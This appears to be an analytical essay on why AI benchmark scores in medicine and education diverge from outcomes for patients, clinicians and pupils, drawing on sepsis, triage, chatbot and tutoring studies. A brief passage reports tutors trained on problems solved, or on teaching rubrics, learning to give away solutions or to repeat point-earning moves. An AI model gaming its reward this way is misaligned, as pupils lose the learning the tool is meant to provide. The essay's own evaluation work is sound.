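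Rankings can change with the questions even when one team runs the whole test. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language items at three levels. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines, but between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios based on real laboratory cases. The order of the models differed between levels.

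But the choice of questions can't fully explain the different rankings, because two of the studies used HealthBench and got opposite results. OpenEvidence trailed all three general models when an AI panel applied HealthBench's rubrics, and it led when physicians compared answers directly. The samples and model versions also differed, so these results don't isolate the effect of the scoring method. Still, a physician comparing two answers can reward qualities the rubric doesn't mention, such as good sources or a clear recommendation. This freedom probably matters more than whether the judge is human, because AI judges also tended to favour OpenEvidence in direct comparisons.

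Telling the two explanations apart would take fairly little work. Feng and colleagues released their questions, answers and ratings, so the NYU physicians could score the same answers on their own four-point scale. If OpenEvidence still won, the questions or the newer versions would be the more likely cause. If it lost, the more likely cause would be the scoring method or the choice of raters.

The way researchers accessed the products may also have affected the results. The NYU researchers used APIs for the general models but typed every question into the specialised tools' websites, because they had no API for them. They declined a referee's suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, arguing that these are part of what a doctor gets from each product. Wu and colleagues tested some specialised products both ways, and the manual results were worse in every case. The two sets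 of tests were run on different dates, so product updates may explain some of the gap. If manual entry does produce worse results, NYU's method understated what the specialised tools can do through an API, but it may have been closer to what doctors see on their screens.

When Wu and colleagues added instructions that asked for a complete answer, the general models improved and the specialised tools got worse, probably because the specialised tools already contain their own instructions. As a group, the specialised tools stayed ahead with or without the added instructions, but an evaluator who used only one prompt could have reported a much larger or smaller gap.

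NOHARM also depended on which companies agreed to take part. The researchers first tested products by hand and gave each company its own results. In June, they published sample cases, the rubric and their code to reassure companies that had not yet given them API access. UpToDate's tool doesn't appear in the paper. The four tied tools are therefore the ones whose makers allowed the test, and a company that had seen a poor result could have stayed out. Publishing the samples risked contamination, so Wu and colleagues kept 70% of the cases private and deliberately trained two models on the public ones. Both models became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the ranked systems showed that pattern.

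These evaluations also share researchers. Ethan Goh and at least three other NOHARM researchers worked on MedHELM, as did Yifan Mai, who helped plan the rematch with OpenEvidence. Such overlap is normal in a small field and isn't evidence of bias, but agreement between these projects would be weaker confirmation than agreement between projects with no researchers in common.

OpenEvidence, the company with the most at stake, chose the pool of questions and recruited the judges for the rematch. That is a good reason to trust the rematch's ranking less than one from an independent team. Yet the rematch is easier to check than NYU's physician study, because anyone can download its questions, answers and ratings, whereas NYU's full set of 100 questions remains private.

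## Medical AI scores compared with results among patients and clinicians

The studies that disagree about OpenEvidence all scored written answers, and none followed patients to see whether the advice helped. Studies of patients, clinicians or ordinary users often find results well below the published scores. This difference is the deployment gap. It has several causes, and a benchmark audit would reveal only some of them.

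### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health record company Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which is a statistical formula much simpler than a language model.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 in the information sheet for its sepsis prediction tool. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In 2021, researchers in Michigan published a test of the tool on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

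Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, while the Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, while the Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. This difference matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its predictors, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, so it could be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat.

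Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the disagreement was about definitions. That is fair to Epic, but a hospital buys an early warning system to find cases its doctors haven't noticed, and Epic's figure gave little information about those cases.

The alerts also burdened staff, who had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case of sepsis. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those had sepsis, so the alerts found sepsis in at most 2.4% of all patients. In a later study, 5.9% of the same hospital's patients had sepsis. This rough comparison suggests that the model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that it flags, was well under 50%.

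*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan had already paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. The sudden change in the kind of patients may have made the model perform worse. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives scores from 0.47 to 0.83 for outside checks of the first version, so the top of Epic's range was achievable at some hospitals, but a buyer couldn't assume the same result.

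Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each hospital trains it on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared both versions on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases:

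| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest to highest site | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, and this time Epic's own figures (0.83 to 0.86) were about right. But the score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many cases that a lower one would catch.

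The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. In Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If the model detects 60% of the rest, it detects about 42% of the total.

The study didn't test whether version 2 saves lives. Version 2 was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals as of August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. A good result for "the Epic Sepsis Model" may therefore apply to a version that a given hospital doesn't use.

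### Members of the public using chatbots in the Oxford study

Unlike a sepsis model, which runs without user input, a chatbot depends on what its user types. A randomised study from Oxford suggests that a high-scoring chatbot can perform far worse as a result. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a new mother who is constantly out of breath and exhausted. They then had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, for example see a GP or go to hospital.

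The study had 1,298 participants in the UK and ten scenarios. Three groups each used one assigned model, and 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds* names the models as GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024. The personal website dhart31 gives the group sizes as 340, 343 and 314, with 301 people in a control group that could use any source it liked. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports the main results:

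| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | at most 34.5% | about 43% |
| People using other sources | 47% | about 43% |

The 60-point drop in the first column is the best-known result. The second column probably matters more, because a patient who goes to hospital mistaken about their condition will still see a doctor. The drop there is only about 13 points, partly because the models did poorly even without users. A buyer who saw only the 94.9% score would therefore have overestimated how well the models perform on their own.

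The Oxford team found that participants often didn't know which details to give, that small changes in wording produced very different answers, and that the replies mixed good and bad advice. But when the researchers tested the models alone, somebody had already selected the relevant facts and written them in order. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap. Doctors normally close it by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

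The 60-point gap may not apply to today's patients. The participants were acting out somebody else's illness, and a person with a real headache might describe it better (or, if frightened, worse). Newer models may also be better at asking for missing details. No completed replication with human users and models from 2025 or 2026 seems to have appeared, so the size of the gap with current models is unknown. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* tested whether newer models ask key questions first, but without human users. A registered trial, whose entry Syfrah reproduces, is designed to compare laypeople using DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine.

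### Clinicians using AI Consult in Kenya

Clinicians should be better than the public at describing a case and spotting bad advice. The best evidence on this comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and can diagnose and prescribe. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends visit notes to GPT-4o and returns advice. In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get the advice.

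In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The system's advice would score very well on a leaderboard, since it matched local guidelines in 99% of visits and contained invented or inaccurate content in only 3.4%. In one such error, the system read "FGC" as female genital circumcision when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

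The same reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%. Only 14 responses failed the guideline test, so a benchmark that scored guideline agreement alone would have missed at least 101 of the 115.

In 62% of visits, the clinicians changed nothing after reading the advice. They at least partly followed 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. The tool still looks useful in absolute numbers, since it removed or reduced a risk in 118 visits and clinicians followed harmful advice in 67. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

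At least part of the difference can be explained without assuming that clinicians are drawn to bad advice. When Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the 37 most serious cases, many turned out to be judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing a plan.

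In January 2025, Penda redesigned the tool to check notes automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal before they can continue. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the redesigned tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the notes, the reductions were 19% and 22%, so using an LLM judge would have made the treatment benefit look much larger. Penda and OpenAI employed nearly all of the researchers.

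Fewer errors in the notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that measured outcomes directly. Researchers randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to the second version and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

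The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The uneven spread of patients may explain the reversal, since one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group. The 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. It was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

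The notes did improve. With AI, the odds that a reviewer judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The trial found no difference in the correct use of antibiotics. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement in the notes may reflect the AI's writing more than the clinician's care. The same doubt applies to the fall in errors that Korom and colleagues reported, because the physicians who judged those errors also worked from the notes.

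The trial also shows that some of the possible benefit was lost in how clinicians responded to the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it in full in 19.5% of cases and in part in 57.3%. The experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. A newer model that gives better answers wouldn't necessarily improve those decisions.

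### The dispute over ChatGPT Health and emergencies

In Oxford and Nairobi, high scores for the models promised more than people got out of them. OpenAI has argued that a test of its own product erred in the opposite direction. ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, launched on 7 January 2026. Within four days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used 60 written cases in 16 versions each, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency:

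- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment in the next few weeks
- C: get medical attention in the next day or two
- D: go to the emergency department

ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, choosing a less urgent level than the answer key. This is the 52% rate that made headlines. All 64 responses came from four cases covering two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%. Both rates depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the true rate for emergencies in general.

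OpenAI objected mainly to the format. According to an OpenAI spokesperson's statement in a news summary by Advisory Board (2026), the prompt demanded a single letter and barred follow-up questions, while the product is meant for conversations in which people add context. Kucharski quotes a post by a member of OpenAI's health team, which reports that when the test was re-run with natural replies allowed, the model's reply included a request for more information in over 80% of the apparently concerning cases. Such a request is reasonable, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result doesn't show whether the model would eventually have advised the patient to go to hospital.

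Researchers at Macquarie University in Australia examined the format independently. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the original cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the same four emergency cases, the share of under-triaged responses depended heavily on how the models had to answer:

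| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Free text did worse, but every free-text "miss" was advice to see a doctor the same day, often with instructions to go straight to the emergency department if, say, a glucose reading was high. The scale has no level for "today", so the two LLM judges that converted the answers into letters put them under C. The lower score is therefore weaker evidence against OpenAI's argument than it first seems. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their claim, made in an earlier version, that natural conversation rescues the models' triage. They can still show that the score changes with the format. But the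 models gave a new answer each time, so the study can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored.

The first experiment, which used a different asthma case, gives the clearest example of a score that was too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered answer, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 improved from 4 correct answers to 25, and two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. A leaderboard based on the lettered answers would have put Claude far ahead on this case, even though all of these models gave the correct advice in free text.

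The answer key is also disputed. The Macquarie team's physician didn't accept that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once. Three other physicians, who agreed closely with each other, thought the patient did, and saw the rising carbon dioxide as a sign of failing breathing. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's rate would be 5 out of 32, or 16%.

None of this shows that ChatGPT Health is safe. The Macquarie team couldn't test it because it wasn't available in their region. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that, for a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal results. The criticism of the letter format doesn't explain this difference, because both sets used the same answer format.

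OpenEvidence was later tested on the same 60 cases and under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, as Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. It also told 68% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, about the same as ChatGPT Health. Newer general models still under-triage, which is the more dangerous error. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory scenarios, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

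### Which causes an audit of the benchmark could find

| Cause of the gap | Example | Could an audit of the benchmark find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Epic's version 2 varied from 0.82 to 0.92 between health systems | Partly: records show whom the test covered, but not how the next hospital will fare |
| Different task format | Letters against free text in triage | Yes, by running the same items in several formats |
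| Human use | Oxford participants left out details or misjudged the replies | No, this needs human users |
| Workflow | Penda's clinicians passed over good advice | No, this needs a study in the clinic |
| Changed software | Over 100 organisations still had Epic's version 1 | Yes, if the evaluation record and the product both state the version |

An audit would probably have helped most with Epic's first model. An auditor with access to the development data could have seen how Epic defined sepsis, removed the scores that came after treatment began, and recalculated the AUC without recruiting new patients. It's unclear from Michigan's result how much of the drop came from each cause, because the definition, the timing and the patients all changed at once. An auditor could change these one at a time, starting by applying Epic's definition to Michigan's patients.

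The triage test's published data were enough to show that the 52% came from two conditions. Running the items in a second format took more work but didn't require patients. The Macquarie team also suggests a step between a fixed question and a real user, in which evaluators write the patient's replies in advance, let the model ask its questions, and score only its final advice. This would show whether a model asks for the glucose reading and what it does with the answer, but not whether a frightened person at home understands the question.

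Detecting failures in how people use a model requires human participants, but a moderately sized study can do it if it keeps the chat logs. If a reply named the right condition and the participant didn't, the problem was how the participant interpreted the reply. If the reply was also wrong, a researcher can add the details missing from the participant's messages and check whether the model then names the right condition.

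Workflow is the hardest to test. An auditor could have confirmed all 1,469 guideline ratings at Penda without learning whether patients got better. The later trial measured that, but even with 9,691 patients it couldn't confirm or rule out a modest benefit. Detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths or hospital admissions, would probably take more than 100,000 patients. Few hospitals could run such a trial for one purchase, but most could record which advice their staff followed and have a physician review a sample.

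## Education leaderboards compared with what pupils learn

A patient benefits from the right treatment whether the doctor or the software thought of it, but a pupil eventually has to manage without the software. An AI tool can write excellent explanations, and even help pupils hand in excellent work, without teaching them much. Education leaderboards score what a model writes. Far fewer studies have measured what people could do on their own after using AI, and so far these studies give little reason to choose an AI tutor by its rank.

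### What the rankings ask a model to do

The simplest kind of ranking tests what a model knows about teaching. For *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues took 920 multiple-choice questions from exams that help decide teachers' careers in Chile, and another 223 on special education. They work at Fab Inc and AI-for-Education, which runs the leaderboard and has no obvious stake in the models.

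- Item: A preschool wants children to describe a property of something natural, such as its texture. Which child does this: (A) Santiago, who draws stones, (B) Pablo, who notices his reflection in a spoon, (C) Maria, who collects leaves, or (D) Soledad, who rubs some seeds and says "Prickly"?
- Score: One point for D.

By June 2025, Lelièvre and colleagues had tested 97 models, which scored between 28% and 89% on the general questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 88.8%, but the next two models were within 1.4 points and the margin of error is about 2 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The researchers estimate that a trainee teacher would score about 50%. A model that scores higher isn't necessarily a better teacher than the trainee, who can also notice when a pupil has stopped listening.

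They also dropped about 10% of the questions after 31 of 36 models had missed them and a closer look had found flaws. Like OpenEvidence's second review, this check could catch faults only in questions that models got wrong, but here a teaching expert had already read every question.

Other rankings test how well models mark pupils' work. The Learning Agency's *Educational AI Leaderboard* covers scoring persuasive essays and diagnosing mistakes in mathematics. In a mathematics item, the model sees a pupil's multiple-choice answer, sometimes with a written explanation, and has to identify the misconception behind it. The Learning Agency took the answers from Eedi, a UK learning platform, and human annotators supplied the labels used to score the models.

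The agency says both of its test sets are private, which would make them sequestered tests. A reader commented under the announcement that both seemed to be available on GitHub, a public site for code and data. An open contest with more than 1,850 teams had also used the mathematics data, according to The Learning Agency's *Case Study* (2025). Neither proves a leak, because a contest can publish practice data and hold back the final questions. But a district can't tell from the word "private" which items developers have seen.

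Vals AI's *SAGE* ranks models on marking handwritten mathematics. In October 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first with only 56.1%. Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small Google model that anyone can download, scored 55.0%. Errors at that rate would matter to a teacher who relied on the marks, regardless of their effect on pupils' learning.

*TutorBench* comes closer to tutoring. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues (2025), all from the data company Scale AI, wrote its 1,490 items, which cover six science, mathematics and computing subjects at high-school level. More than half include an image, such as a photo of a student's work.

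- Item: A student shares a partly solved statistics problem, and the model has to give a hint.
- Score: An LLM judge applies a rubric written for that item. Important criteria earn 5 points and minor ones earn 1. A serious failure, such as giving away the answer, costs 5.

The final score is the points earned, after penalties, divided by the points available. Suppose a rubric has two important criteria and two minor ones, worth 12 points in total, and a 5-point penalty for revealing the answer. A reply that meets all four criteria but reveals the answer gets (12 − 5)/12, or 58%. So a reply that should only give a hint can reveal the answer and still score higher than every model's average on the leaderboard except the leader's.

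The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with human raters slightly more often than they agreed with each other (0.78 against 0.75 on 250 items). This is decent evidence that the judge applies the rubrics properly, but it can't show that high-scoring replies help students learn.

Oxford University Press's L2-Bench has more than 1,000 language-teaching tasks, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback. *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?* (Knight and Edgell, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came first of nine models with 85.5% and Magistral Small came last with 50.7%. The scoring uses experts' descriptions of good work. Models did worse when the learners were younger or less proficient, and the benchmark doesn't yet test multi-turn conversations. The publisher has a commercial interest because it sells language courses. Its article also stresses the value of high-quality educational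 training data, which a publisher is well placed to supply.

### Meta's lead on a benchmark run by Scale AI

Muse Spark ranks first on Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard with 68.6%, give or take 1 point. GPT-5.4 Pro is second with 56.6%, and the models in second to thirteenth place are within four points of each other. The newest models on the list date from the spring of 2026.

Muse Spark belongs to Meta, which paid $14.3 billion in 2025 for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also hired Scale AI's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who now leads the unit that built Muse Spark. None of these facts appears on the leaderboard page.

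There is no evidence that Meta had special access to the test. A 12-point lead is far too large to be noise, but it could come from better tutoring, training on similar rubrics, or contamination. Contamination could have happened without help from Scale AI, since Srinivasa and colleagues published a sample of the items and planned to release the rest. An auditor would want to know who ran Muse Spark on the test, which items Scale AI had released by then, and whether anyone at Meta could see the unreleased ones.

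Scale Labs also reads too much into the low scores. It takes an earlier leader's score of 55.7% to mean that even the strongest model fails nearly half of the essential criteria for tutoring. But Srinivasa and colleagues kept an item only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it, so the benchmark will produce low scores even if models handle most ordinary questions well.

In *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, edtechinsiders quotes a venture capitalist who says that a team of Stanford students got onto the TutorBench leaderboard within a few weeks. She took this as a sign of how fast AI tutors are improving, but it might equally show that a few weeks of work can raise a score. According to the newsletter, most education companies don't run these benchmarks on their products, so a district can usually look up a model's score but not the score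 of the tool it is buying.

### The Turkish experiment and its guarded tutor

In Turkey, Bastani and colleagues let one group of high-school pupils practise for a mathematics exam with a general-purpose chatbot. A second group used a chatbot designed for tutoring, which gave hints but not the answer, and a third worked through practice problems in a textbook. All three groups then took the exam without AI.

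*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a review for Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, reports that pupils with the general chatbot did better than the textbook group during practice and substantially worse in the exam. A leaderboard of practice scores would have ranked the chatbot above the textbook, the reverse of their order by exam score.

The guarded tutor also helped during practice, and its pupils did about as well in the exam as the textbook group. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they didn't raise exam results, so a company that cites this experiment as proof that guarded tutors do so is claiming too much.

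### What other trials found

The SCALE review started from 818 papers that its authors had collected by October 2025. Only 20 gave strong causal evidence about the effects of AI on pupils or teachers. Fourteen of these dealt with students, half of them at universities and half in high schools, and none took place in a US school. A US district that wanted a rigorous trial of a pupil-facing tool in a setting like its own would have found nothing in the review. (The review draws mostly on preprints, so it may have missed some journal articles.)

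The exam results in these studies are mixed. In the United States, college students with automated feedback and a tutoring chatbot did better on homework but not in the exam. In Brazil, AI feedback on practice essays improved high-school students' scores in a high-stakes writing exam, so gains made with a tool can extend to exams.

Some of the clearest gains come from AI that works through a human tutor. Tutor CoPilot suggests replies for tutors to use while they teach online. In a randomised trial with 900 tutors, it made students 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if their tutor had a low rating. LearnLM, a Google system that drafts messages for tutors to send, raised performance on later topics by 5.5 points in a trial in UK classrooms. A school can't infer from either result how well the same model would teach on its own.

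*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent trials, tested AI tutors working alone. In the trial, 2,383 adults answered part of a practice GRE, a US admissions test for graduate school. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test without help. The AI groups gained 6.2 percentage points more than the video group, which is about 1.7 extra correct answers out of 27, or 0.38 standard deviations.

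The difference between AI and human tutoring was 0.6 points in favour of the humans, small enough for Northcutt and colleagues to call the two equivalent. They found equivalence for the mathematics section and for both sections combined, but not for the verbal section alone. The comparison involved only 140 sessions with human tutors, and equivalence in mathematics was no longer established in one check that allowed for students sharing a tutor. The evidence for a gain over no tutoring is much stronger, but the trial had no group that did practice problems without a tutor, so some of the gain may have come from an hour of practice and not from the tutor.

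An hour-long study with paid adults is also very different from a school year. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month trial in high schools in which an AI tutor chose each student's next problem. These students did better in an unaided final exam than students who got the problems in a fixed order. The trial supports adapting the order of practice, but it doesn't show what the chatbot itself added. In another long study, many students had access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, but used it for little real tutoring. A benchmark can't detect this problem, because every item starts with a student who has already asked for help.

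Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of AI tutoring. About 86% had evidence on teaching quality or something stronger, but only 10 measured human learning, and only one tested whether learning lasted or carried over to new material. These figures show how rarely researchers have checked whether tutoring that looks good works, but they aren't failure rates, because many of the studies never set out to measure learning.

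### Why task success and learning can give opposite orders

Suppose two pupils can each solve 5 of 10 problems alone. The first uses a chatbot that solves the other five, so she scores 10 in practice, but she learns nothing and scores 5 in the exam. The second gets hints and solves 7 problems in practice and the same 7 in the exam. The chatbot ranks above the hints on practice scores but below them on exam scores, even though both measurements are accurate.

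The practice score reflects both the pupil's own ability and the tool's help, which is not available in the exam. If the tool also does the thinking that would have built that ability, pupils learn less the more it helps them. Fesler and colleagues describe a German experiment consistent with this, in which students who did research with a general chatbot reported less mental effort and produced weaker arguments than students who used a search engine.

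Developers face the same conflict when they train a tutor. Adak and colleagues cite work with simulated students in which rewarding a tutor for problems solved immediately made it give away more solutions. Stricter teaching rules led students to finish fewer problems in the short term.

Votes may not help either. In a small laboratory study in the SCALE review, high-school-aged students rated a chatbot that led them through questions as less helpful than one that simply gave the answers. A classroom version of Arena could therefore reward the tools that leave pupils with the least to do. (Trainee teachers in another study did see a questioning chatbot as better support for independent thinking, so this may depend on who votes.)

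Doing well in tutored practice doesn't have to conflict with learning. In the GRE trial's mathematics sessions, where the tutors had instructions to teach the method and not give answers, students who got more practice problems right tended to gain more on the unaided test. But more motivated students may have done better on both, so the correlation doesn't show that the practice caused the gain.

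A rubric that penalises giving away the answer, like TutorBench's, addresses the most obvious failure, but it still scores the tutor's words. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) found that optimising an AI tutor for a teaching rubric made its tutoring worse. Many such rubrics mark each move separately and average the marks, so a tutor could learn to repeat whatever earns points regardless of what the pupil needs. The paper recommends that benchmark authors publish the behaviour that would earn the highest possible score. If that behaviour is a fixed template or one repeated activity, developers shouldn't train on the benchmark.

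### Whether any leaderboard predicts learning

Nobody appears to have tested the Pedagogy Benchmark, the Learning Agency's leaderboard, TutorBench or L2-Bench against what pupils later learned. The closest comparison comes from the GRE trial, where Northcutt and colleagues also ranked the same AI tutors in other ways. They had 51 expert tutors compare the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. They also used software to look for six teaching behaviours in the transcripts, such as asking the student to explain an answer.

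The experts' rankings separated most pairs of models clearly, with Anthropic's Opus models doing especially well. The learning results didn't separate the models at all. A test for any difference among 12 AI tutors gave a p-value of 0.755, which means that gaps of this size would be quite ordinary if all 12 taught equally well. The second column below averages the share of sessions in which each of the six behaviours appeared:

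| Tutor | Teaching behaviours | Learning gain in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89% | 12.6 (9.8 to 15.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra-high reasoning | 87% | 16.0 (13.7 to 18.4) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 71% | 15.7 (13.4 to 17.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 15.4 (13.1 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 66% | 12.1 (9.7 to 14.5) |
| Human tutors | 61% | 14.9 (12.4 to 17.3) |
| No tutoring | not applicable | 7.8 (5.8 to 9.7) |

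Opus 5 showed the behaviours most often but ranked tenth of the 12 AI tutors for how much students learned. The human tutors showed them least often, yet their students gained more than those of most AI tutors. The human tutors' count was low partly because they spoke while the AI tutors typed. For example, one of the six rules counts solutions of at least 140 words in a single message, which is a normal length in a chat but a long time to speak without a break on a video call.

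The trial was too small to show that all the AI tutors teach equally well. Each had only about 160 sessions, so the trial could reliably detect a gap between two tutors only if it was at least about 5 points, and the best and worst tutors were only 3.9 points apart. With this much variation between students, reliably detecting a 2-point gap would take nearly 900 sessions per tutor, or more than 10,000 for all 12. Even if the experts are right about which models teach better, this trial would probably have missed the difference.

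*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared language models' behaviour on teaching tasks with experts' behaviour and with measures of pupils' learning. The models behaved more like each other than like the experts, and their shared biases were often associated with worse learning. Combining several models and giving more weight to those with higher benchmark scores made this mismatch worse. About half of the variation in the mismatch was common to all the models, so a school might gain little by switching to a higher-ranked one.

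A buyer can act on the price differences in the GRE trial more easily than on the ranks. An hour of tutoring, including the lesson plan and practice problems, cost about 7 cents in computing with Gemma 4 31B and about $21 with GPT-5.5 Pro. The mean gains were 13.1 points with Gemma and 15.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro, but the trial was too small to confirm the difference. A district would need some other reason to pay 300 times as much. Handshake AI, which funded the trial and employs its authors, has released the data, so others can check these figures.

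### The case for quick benchmarks

Benchmark authors don't usually claim to measure learning. *MathTutorBench* (2025), which tests mathematics tutoring, says it is a quick and cheap way to compare models during development and isn't meant to replace studies of learning outcomes. Speed is an advantage because new models can come out before a trial is published. Northcutt and colleagues ran their trial over two months in the summer of 2026, and by the time they published it in September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were already out. They give this as one reason for not following students for longer. They also offered participants $50 a session, or more than $120,000 for the sessions they analysed, excluding any pay for tutors.

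Benchmarks can also reveal faults that matter in a classroom. Students in the GRE trial could dispute the answer to a practice problem, and with GPT-5.4 mini they disputed about 11% of the mathematics answers. Models whose examples the experts had rated as more accurate tended to get fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in mathematics. A school could therefore have learned of this problem from an expert review of a few hundred lesson plans before any pupil used the tool. The review would not have predicted the learning results, since students using GPT-5.4 mini gained 13.0 points, about as much as students using several larger models.

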